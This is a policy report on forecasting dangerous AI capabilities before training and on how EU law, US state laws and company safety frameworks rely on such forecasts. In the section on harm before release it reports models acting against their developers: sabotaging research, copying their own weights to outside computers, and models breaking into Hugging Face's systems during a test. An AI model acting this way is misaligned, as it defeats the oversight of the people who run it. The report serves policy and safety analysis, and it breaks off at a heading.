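# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities before training, and using the forecasts in regulation

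## Why duties based on capability need a forecast

Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities means predicting, before a developer trains an AI model, what harmful things the model will be able to do. The forecasts matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, which are built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies. A single frontier model can write software, answer questions in biology and operate a computer, and these skills also have harmful uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, points out that a model that writes working code can help write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers might help someone plan an attack.

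Governments and companies have responded with rules that depend on what a model can do. If a model can break into well-defended computer networks on its own, for instance, its developer may have to guard it more closely or keep it off the market. Some of the safeguards take months to build, but nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer that waits for the test result can therefore have a dangerous model and no safeguards ready to contain it. For the safeguards to be ready in time, somebody has to estimate the model's abilities before training starts.

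### From plan to release

Developers make a frontier model in stages and learn different things at each. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives a timeline of the early stages. Companies publish little about how they work, so the timings are approximate, and practice differs between companies.

Planning starts 3 to 12 months before training, when the developer has a design concept, an approximate model size and a limit on compute, the amount of computation it can use. Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Between one and three months before training, engineers choose the architecture and decide roughly how much data to train on. Two to six weeks before the full training run, the team trains much smaller versions of the model to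 check the design and settle the details. In the last two weeks or less, the developer commits its chips and fixes the configuration. By then it has a good estimate of how much compute the run will use, but it has not yet seen what the model can do.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During this stage, the developer can track the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and can save and test copies of the partly trained model. Company safety policies commonly schedule tests during training as well as before and after release, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR. But a copy from the middle of pretraining has only learned to continue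 text and is poor at following instructions or working through a long task, so a low score gives little reassurance.

Post-training shapes how the model behaves and solves tasks. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for good outputs. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. Tests for dangerous capabilities first become meaningful at this stage, which is late in a training run that typically lasts two to six months, according to Erben and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs. More of a model's final ability therefore now depends on steps that a small pretraining trial does not cover.

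Once training ends, the company's own staff use the model, often for months before the public can, as *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney) describes. The company then releases the model and continues to update it. This sequence can be shorter when a company puts an existing model through a large new round of post-training. That work needs no new architecture and perhaps few trial runs, so there is less time for a warning.

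Even for a finished model, measured danger depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model to show the most it can do. They can write better prompts, give the model tools, train it further on the kind of task being tested or let it compute for longer. A failed test shows only that the model failed with the help it was given. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and broad proposal for governing these models, that the assessed risk can change after release as people find new ways to enhance a model. Likewise, a forecast that a model will not be able to do something means little unless the forecaster also specifies which tools the model will have and how many attempts it will get.

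### Compute or capability as the trigger

A rule-maker who wants to single out dangerous models has to choose something to measure. One option is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), and a developer that expects to exceed it must notify the European Commission. Training compute is an attractive measure because a developer can calculate it in advance. For a standard design, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so its developer would know before training that it would exceed the threshold. Outsiders can also check the figure, for example through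 the companies that rent out the chips.

Compute is a weak guide to danger. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, and training totals exclude the compute used to run the model. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of pretraining would work poorly once companies found other ways to improve models. Erben and colleagues recommend keeping compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, but advise against using compute to track any specific ability.

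A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability that triggers specified safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Capability thresholds are much closer to what people worry about, but it is much harder to know early whether a model will reach one. The Critical level is especially awkward because its safeguards are due when tests are only beginning to be informative.

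Regulators could also limit harm directly. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider such limits ideal in theory but unusable as a strict rule for now, because estimates of harm from AI are so unreliable. They recommend using compute as a first filter and measured capability as the main trigger, with estimates of harm helping to decide where to set the capability thresholds.

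That is a sensible division of labour, but it leaves a gap of several months in which the duty depends on capability and the only firm number is compute. A forecast is one way to fill the gap. Another is to assume the worst about every very large run, which is itself a very crude forecast. Anderljung and colleagues came close to this in 2023, when they called it prudent for regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models *could* be dangerous enough to need regulation. Under this approach, some models would get expensive protection that they turn out not to need. A third option is for the developer to train first, test afterwards and withhold the model until the safeguards are ready, but this works only if an unreleased model can do no harm.

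### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful model can hurt people while it is still inside the company that developed it, and describes three ways this could happen. Testing a product just before sale makes sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful model can hurt people who never use it.

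Thieves could take the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model, and run it without the developer's restrictions. Employees could misuse the model without anyone outside the company knowing it exists. The model itself could also act in unintended ways during training, testing or everyday internal use, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. The risk of theft undermines the plan of keeping the model private. A company can end misuse by customers by withdrawing a model from the public, but METR observes that stopping a training run does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. METR grants that secrecy gives some protection and that testing before release remains necessary. Acharya and Delaney judge that the industry's current security is likely insufficient against sophisticated attackers such as nation-states.

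In January 2025, the danger from a model's own actions was still mostly theoretical. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models, one of them unreleased, had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test with deliberately reduced safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

Some safeguards therefore have to exist as soon as the weights do, and several are slow to build. Isolated test environments are a well-documented example. In early August 2026, OpenAI ran internal tests on Astra, a model it had not released, and concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It then required much stricter isolation of the computers that run such models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)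 described substantial engineering work, delays to research and a two-week pause in some training. When it appeared, eleven days after the finding, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments. The company had also expanded its automated monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. A developer can reserve that capacity most easily when it first allocates its chips.

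Securing a model's weights is also slow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, chiefly to improve the protection of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). No incident had forced the decision. The six weeks are only the extra time, and the whole job may well take longer. The work also needs people. Rojas (2026) reports, in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety-related projects. Outside evaluators and regulators have far fewer specialists to move, so they need notice even more. Even filters that block harmful requests take time, because somebody has to collect examples of what to block and then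 pay skilled people to try to get past the filters.

Suppose a security upgrade takes six months and a training run takes four. If a developer starts the upgrade when a test at the end of training comes back positive, it will finish six months late, and if it starts on the first day of training, it will still finish two months late. To finish on time, it must start two months before training, when the architecture is still under discussion and the compute estimate is rough. These durations are invented, but whenever a safeguard takes longer to build than the model takes to train, the developer must decide on it before there is a model to test.

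### Four questions under one name

People who disagree about whether AI progress is predictable are often answering different questions: what loss a training run will reach, which tasks the model will be able to do, whether it will cross a stated capability threshold, or what harm would follow.

Loss is the easiest to forecast because it falls so regularly as compute and data increase that researchers can fit a formula to small runs and extend it to large ones. But a low loss is not dangerous in itself, and Caputo describes its link to practical ability as reasonably good but far from exact, with some models doing worse than expected in real use and others showing abilities that nobody had predicted. Thresholds are also hard to forecast because somebody must decide whether a set of test scores amounts to, say, "critical" hacking ability, and the answer depends on the threshold's wording and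 on how hard the testers tried. Researchers can therefore forecast loss very well and still forecast poorly whether a safeguard will be due.

The table gives an invented example of each.

| Question | A forecast that someone could check | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| What loss will the run reach? | 90% chance that loss on a named set of texts is between 1.70 and 1.74 when pretraining ends | A measurement on the last day of pretraining |
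| What tasks will the model do? | 80% chance that by 1 June it solves 60 to 75% of 200 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each | The same exercises, with the same tools and attempts |
| Will it cross a stated threshold? | 30% chance that the developer classifies it as "critical" before release | The developer's published decision |
| What harm would follow? | 5% chance that its misuse causes over $1 billion of damage within a year of release | Incident records, if investigators can trace the cause |

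From here on, this report covers forecasts of loss, task performance and thresholds. Harm is a separate field of study. It depends on who obtains the model and how well their targets defend themselves. A convincing forecast of harm may also lead people to prevent it, which makes it hard to tell whether the forecast was right.

### How to judge a forecast

To use a forecast, a developer or regulator needs to know when it was made and when it falls due. The claim "Models will soon be dangerous" can't be tested, because "soon" sets no deadline. The date a forecast was made matters because predicting a test score halfway through training is much easier than predicting it before training starts, but leaves less time to prepare.

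A forecast also needs a measure, specific enough that two people would agree on the result, and a probability or a range. A range can be too wide to help. A predicted score of "between 5% and 95%" will nearly always prove correct, but a security team can't use it to decide whether to start work. Probabilities are usually judged by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happened and 0.81 if it did not. Because unlikely things do happen, a method has to be judged over many forecasts rather than by a single score. Erben and colleagues mention that regulators could use such a record: an authority could require developers to predict their own test results, and impose further requirements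 on those that predict badly.

Finally, there has to be a later result to compare the forecast with, and for dangerous capabilities this can be the hardest part to get. In August 2026, OpenAI found that it could not rule out critical ability in Astra. A forecaster who had given a 70% chance that Astra would reach the Critical level could not have scored that forecast from the announcement.

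## What laws require before a model is trained

Almost no law requires a developer to predict what a model will be able to do. Duties that arise before training mostly concern inputs, especially the amount of compute the developer plans to use. The European Union comes closest to requiring capability forecasts, through a voluntary code. American federal rules covered training plans until January 2025. The state laws that followed apply mainly to companies' general policies and to the release of models.

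### Notification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has a special class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these capabilities before training, so Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer of a model in this class must assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers.

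Article 52 requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or within two weeks of learning that it will. The deadline can therefore fall before the model meets the threshold. According to Recital 112, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, companies allocate compute in advance and so can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. The Commission's online text of *Article 52*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, retains the duty to notify.

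Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate its total training compute before it starts the main pretraining run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If not, it must keep track of its actual and expected compute use, and notify the Commission if the total later looks likely to pass the threshold. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

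The notification can be very short. It must give the compute estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the developer arrived at it. It need not describe what the model is expected to do or when training will end. The duty applies to companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Models that a company builds only for its own staff can also do harm, but it is less clear how far the duty covers them, because the Act's definitions centre on models that reach the market.

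Notice can also come well before the other obligations, which under the guidelines begin as soon as the model meets the condition in Article 51. A run planned for 5 × 10^25 FLOP passes the threshold about a fifth of the way through, so the duties to assess risks and secure the model would begin at that point.

Compute may not remain the only trigger, because the Act allows the Commission to add benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) to the criteria. If the Commission made a certain benchmark score a trigger, Article 52 would require a developer to give notice once it knew that its model was going to reach that score. The developer would need a capability forecast to know this in advance. The rule's effect would depend largely on how much effort the Commission expected developers to put into forecasting, since a company that was not expected to make a forecast could skip it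 and say it hadn't known.

### Two ways to estimate compute

The European Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and describes two. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the share of that peak the chips achieve.

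Take an invented developer that plans to use 6,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. The guidelines put this chip's peak speed at 989 trillion operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so the developer expects to achieve 40% of the peak:

C = 6,000 × 5,184,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The architecture method applies the six-operations rule of thumb, C ≈ 6 × P × D, to the number of parameters (P) and training tokens (D). Suppose the same run will train a model with 150 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens:

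C ≈ 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Both estimates exceed the threshold, so the developer must notify the Commission. They differ by about 14%, well within the permitted error. But if the chips achieve only 30% of their peak speed, the hardware method gives 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. When a run is close to the threshold, the duty to notify can therefore depend on a guess about how efficiently the chips will run. When a run is several times larger than the threshold, an error of 30% doesn't change whether the developer must notify.

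The rule of six is meant for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models have a "mixture-of-experts" design and use only some of their parameters for each token. The developer of such a model would have to count only those parameters, or the formula would give too high a figure.

Under the guidelines, a developer counts the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data (training examples written by a model). A developer that generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100. Testing does not count, and neither do failed experiments whose results the developer throws away.

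Another exclusion, which could matter more for safety, involves distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing, often larger model. The guidelines don't count the compute that went into the existing model, so the new model can acquire much of a larger model's ability while its official compute total stays low.

### Capability forecasts as a defence

A developer whose model exceeds the European threshold can use capability forecasts to contest the model's classification. In its notification, the developer can argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. Under the guidelines, it should include whatever it knows about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, such as benchmark scores forecast from scaling analyses of smaller models. Promising good safeguards is not a valid argument, and the developer's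 obligations continue while the Commission considers the case.

If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially. A forecast that proves too low can therefore lead the Commission to reconsider its decision.

This gives forecasts a narrow legal use. The test is whether the model will match the most advanced models of the day. That standard rises as models improve, so a model could trail the leaders and still be more dangerous than anything available two years earlier. The Commission will also learn most about the least worrying models, because a company with a mediocre model has a reason to submit a forecast, while a company that expects to build the world's best model cannot argue that it will fall short and can submit just the compute figure.

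### Estimated dates for higher risk tiers

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary document that developers can sign and use to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to write a framework for managing systemic risk. For the main risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, the framework must define tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier above any the model has reached.

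For each of these risks, the signatory must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached by any of its existing models. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other developers. It must also explain its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties.

This is a real capability forecast, but it concerns the company as a whole. An answer of "between six and eighteen months from now" would comply without identifying which training run will produce the model. The forecast also doesn't have to arrive before training. A signatory must complete its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and must send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days after that. Suppose a new signatory estimates its compute on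 the day training starts. It has two weeks to notify the Commission, four more to finish the framework and one more to send it. The AI Office could therefore receive the forecast seven weeks into training, when a two-month run would be almost over.

Established signatories will already have a framework on file, but the dates in it may no longer be current. The Code requires signatories to reassess the framework at least once a year, which is a long time in this field, and sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate.

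Other parts of the Code make the forecast more important than its timing suggests. If a signatory can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon become unacceptable, it must act before it proceeds with development. It must also leave a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must take into account how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer with a record of underestimating its models should therefore leave a larger margin. When a signatory releases a model, it must report to the AI Office how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, how its more advanced models may differ in capability, and which new safeguards it intends to add.

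METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, shows what a good answer might look like. It has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the estimated time until a model passes the current highest tier, followed by spaces for the justification, the assumptions and the sources of uncertainty. A developer that entered 4, 9 and 24 months, for example, would be giving a 10% chance that such a model arrives within four months, a 50% chance within nine and a 90% chance within 24. A security team that needs six months to prepare could see from this that delaying its preparations would be risky.

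The template also ties its dates to something that testers can check. In its example, a model reaches a hacking tier when it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The template calls for strong protection of the weights before the company develops such a model, so the company needs some kind of forecast to follow the rule.

The public version of a company's framework doesn't have to include any forecast dates. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its framework under the Code, describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control, but gives no date or probability for reaching any of them. OpenAI may still have made estimates. The Code lets companies leave out of the public version anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive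 commercial information, and the AI Office receives the full text. But without published dates, outsiders cannot judge the accuracy of any forecasts OpenAI has made.

Even with dates, OpenAI's tiers would be hard to score. A model reaches the top tier for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. People could disagree about "many" and "hardened". According to the framework, OpenAI has also sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold only because it could not rule this out. A forecaster would have to know whether to predict when a model gains the ability or when the company can no longer rule it out, which may be much earlier.

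### Two American attempts

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, how they protected the training process and the weights, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

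In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed to collect this information every quarter and to cover activities planned for the next six months. The government could have learned of a training run up to half a year before it began, much earlier than the EU requires. Companies would have had to report their plans and security measures, but not what they expected the model to do. The proposal was not yet final when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

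California's Senate Bill 1047 came closer to requiring a capability forecast. As introduced in February 2024, it would have let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties by determining, before training, that its model would have no hazardous capability, such as the ability to help create weapons that cause mass casualties. The developer had to be able to reasonably exclude that possibility, after allowing for a safety margin and for later improvements to the model. For example, it could find that the new model would score lower on the relevant benchmarks than an existing model that clearly lacked such capabilities. A developer that made an honest error had to report it soon after training and stop operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

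Legislators later removed this exemption. The final bill covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed security against theft, a way to shut the model down completely and a written safety protocol before training one. The bill dealt with the difficulty of forecasting by treating every training run of that size as potentially dangerous. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous.

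### State laws and the federal review

A year later, Newsom signed a less demanding law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Its compute threshold is again 10^26 operations, and it covers a developer that has started training a model and intends to use that much. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. According to the passage reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the framework must cover how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They don't have to estimate when a model will reach those thresholds or file anything about a particular training run before it starts.

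In December 2025, Anthropic became the first major company to set out its plans for complying with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said when it published its framework that it sorts model capabilities into tiers for risks that include cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the thinking behind SB 53. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check their claims. SB 53 does not require dated predictions, though they would suit this purpose well because officials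 could later compare them with the results.

New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes that state's requirements for developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and says that developers can already register. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) identifies the Illinois law, SB 315, as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor could usefully check whether a company's past expectations about its models proved correct, but an audit is not itself a forecast. A federal order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary review of models before release, when the weights have already existed for weeks or months.

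| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties and when they fall due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties for those above $500 million in annual revenue | Published framework; a report on each new model by the time of its release; incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers above $500 million in annual revenue | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Registration open; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
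| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to those in California and New York; yearly independent audits from 2028 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Federal order of June 2026 | Developers that choose to take part | Review before release | Voluntary |

A state official who relied on these duties alone might not learn of a large training run until the developer released the model or reported an incident. New York's registration identifies the companies, but an official would still need to know when each one was training and what it expected to produce.

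### What developers could report

In January 2025, the month Executive Order 14110 ended, Belfield proposed a fuller set of disclosures in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025). Sixteen companies had promised in Seoul in 2024 to assess risks before and during training, and Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, was working out what they should do to keep that promise. The table compares his list with the nearest duty a developer has in Europe around the start of training.

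| What Belfield would have developers report | Nearest European duty around the start of training |
|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates of training | None |
| Expected compute | Notification above 10^25 FLOP |
| A description of the pretraining data, such as how much biological sequence data it contains | None at this stage |
| Expected capability level, and whether it will approach a risk threshold | For signatories of the Code, estimated dates for the next tier, but no prediction for the particular run |
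| How the company will monitor capabilities and risks during training | For signatories, a description of when they will run lighter tests |
| The location, owner, energy source and computing power of the cluster | None |
| Physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures | For signatories, an outline of the safeguards planned for each tier |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | None at this stage; signatories report on testing at release |

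Belfield argues that early notice helps people prepare. Outside testers could reserve staff for the weeks after training ends, and government security agencies could help protect the cluster during the run. Schools and employment services would also have more time to prepare. He thinks that without a warning, governments first hear of a powerful model when the company announces it, and may then overreact.

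Early reports would also make it easier to hold companies to account. Once the model is finished, anyone could compare its abilities with the prediction and check whether the company gave the promised testers as much time as it said it would.

His most practical idea is to check the items against one another. Training time, compute, the amount of data and expected capability should be roughly consistent, and a mismatch would give officials a reason to ask questions. Suppose a company reports that it will run 100,000 H100 chips for 90 days and use 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would deliver about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, fifteen times the reported figure. The mismatch may have an innocent explanation, such as a second model training on the same cluster, but the company should be able to provide it. The check is weaker for capability, because its expected relationship with compute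 is much looser.

Belfield argues that this reporting would be little burden to companies, adding only a small fraction to the cost of a frontier training run, because a run already involves a great deal of planning and internal documentation and companies already have the information. This is convincing for dates, compute and location, but much less so for expected capability. Belfield reasons that companies *should* have capability predictions because they need them to keep their other promises, but that is poor evidence that they do have them, or that the predictions are any good.

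Commercial secrecy is a more serious objection. People could use training dates to help predict release dates, and could infer a good deal about a model's cost and likely performance from its compute. Companies also guard their data closely, partly because they have paid for some of it and partly, according to an allegation Belfield mentions, because disclosure could lead to lawsuits over copyrighted material. He suggests giving the most sensitive details only to trusted bodies such as the company's home government. He does not expect trouble with competition law if companies share information with the public or the government, rather than privately with a few rivals. For most of the items, however, he says only that the benefits and drawbacks "must be weighed against one another", and he leaves open whether, for instance, a company should publish its planned compute.

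The last objection is that disclosure might help attackers, for example by telling them which cluster to target. Belfield doubts that secrecy offers much protection, because a cluster that draws a gigawatt of power makes economic sense mainly for training frontier models, and satellite images can show its power supply. He is more cautious about the details of a company's defences. He would have the company state publicly only that its security meets its commitments, and tell the government the rest, including its rating on a five-level security scale developed by the research organisation RAND. The government would then hold a description of every leading developer's defences, which attackers would have good reason to steal.

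## Company promises to act if a capability appears

American state laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks but leave most of the contents to the companies. Much of what the companies have written consists of if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a specified capability, the company will either have specified safeguards in place or stop work.

### The parts of a commitment

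A full commitment has five parts: a threat, a capability threshold, a test, a safeguard and a consequence if the safeguard is missing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has all five for biological and chemical weapons. The threat is more frequent attacks by terrorists without state backing. A model reaches the "High" threshold if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it meaningfully helps people with basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats.

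OpenAI starts with automated tests, having decided beforehand which scores suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. If it wants more evidence, it can consult experts or commission laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, weighs the results and advises the company's leaders. OpenAI does not release a High model unless it has adequate safeguards against theft and misuse.

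Without conditions for halting work, a company's commitment would only be a plan. The company policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include such conditions for both development and release.

### Agreeing without agreeing on a date

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for such promises in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment. He is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies concerned, and later joined its staff.

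Some people expect dangerous models within a few years and want expensive precautions now. Others think such models are decades away or impossible, and that the precautions would be a waste. Karnofsky suggested that the two groups could instead discuss what a developer should do if a model had a certain ability, such as guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Both groups can accept a promise of strict conditions on such a model without agreeing on when it will arrive, because the promise offers protection if the model arrives and requires very little of the developer if it never does.

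Karnofsky expected early commitments to have flaws. He wanted companies to try them out anyway, so that governments could later base rules on what had worked.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. They also agreed to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", and to publish their frameworks in time for the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

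### Preparation before the threshold

The compromise works best if the safeguards cost nothing until the model crosses the threshold. But a company has to start work on slow safeguards well before then, sometimes before the model exists. Someone therefore has to decide whether a crossing is likely enough to justify the expense, which is the question the sceptic and the worried person had agreed to set aside.

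A company that is willing to stop doesn't need forecasts, because it can finish training and then wait until its safeguards are ready. But stopping does not protect model weights that already exist, and a company in a close race may be unwilling to wait months and break its promise. Companies that are less willing to stop rely more on someone having predicted which safeguards they would need.

Another partial solution is to add an earlier threshold that triggers preparation. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leaders, sets "pre-hazard" thresholds below the thresholds for hazardous capabilities. OpenAI does something similar for AI self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches the High level if it helps each of the company's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. By that point, OpenAI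 expects to have made significant progress on the much larger security and safety investments it will need at the Critical level.

An early threshold is an improvement on a date because testers can observe when a model reaches it. But somebody still has to forecast how long models will take to get from the first threshold to the second. If the safeguards take nine months and models reach the second threshold in four, the early threshold is too close to the second.

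### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the most developed frameworks. The table below compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July; version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025; and the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which first appeared in May 2024. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach.

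| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises before or during training | Delay development if needed, but only in certain competitive situations | Security controls for High models during development; for Critical models, full safeguards during development or a halt | Assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training "where appropriate" |
| Frequency of tests | No fixed interval; a report on risks every three to six months | Before each release or major change that might cross a threshold; no fixed interval | "Regularly"; no fixed interval |
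| Forecasts | No forecast for each model, though the promises to delay depend on what Anthropic and its rivals will "soon" build | Used to decide when safeguards and tests start, with no stated method or probability | Implied by alert thresholds, which should give warning before the next round of tests |

None of the three has to publish a prediction of what a particular model will be able to do. Each uses forecasting indirectly, in a different way.

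Google DeepMind calls dangerous levels of capability Critical Capability Levels. It sets an alert threshold below each one, so that a model that has not yet triggered the alert should not reach the dangerous level before the next tests. Setting the gap between the two requires predicting how much a model could improve between tests. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, a corporate body such as the company's AGI Safety Council reviews and approves a response plan after an alert, so the company decides what the plan contains.

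OpenAI relies on prediction more openly. If a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, OpenAI promises to start work on the safeguards before formally deciding that the model has crossed it. If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI will choose a point partway through to apply the framework. These rules are sensible, but the framework does not define what probability counts as "likely", so two careful people could follow it and start work months apart.

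Anthropic's main instrument is now the Risk Report, which covers existing models, both those it has released and its riskiest internal ones. The reports must explain the company's evidence about capabilities, its safeguards and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic decides that one of its internal models poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

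### Why Critical depends more on prediction than High

Most of OpenAI's safeguards against misuse of a High model are due before outside release. The company can finish training, run its best tests and hold the model back while it builds whatever is missing, so a bad forecast mostly causes delay. OpenAI still needs some foresight, because the security controls are due during development.

A Critical model must have safeguards during development, so a clear positive test result comes too late. OpenAI therefore applies its warning about severe dangers to models forecast to reach Critical as well as to those that have reached it.

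Version 2 also left the safeguards for Critical capabilities undefined. For each kind of Critical capability, it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had a model with such a capability, so it needed a forecast to know when to write the standard and when to start building safeguards to meet it.

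A capability threshold can give little warning. For example, a model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement if it produces a "generational" improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, such as in four weeks, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and a company that waited for it would learn months late that it needed the safeguards. The definition also includes a leading indicator, a research agent better than human scientists. This could give earlier notice if testers can agree on when they have such an agent.

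### Promises that changed

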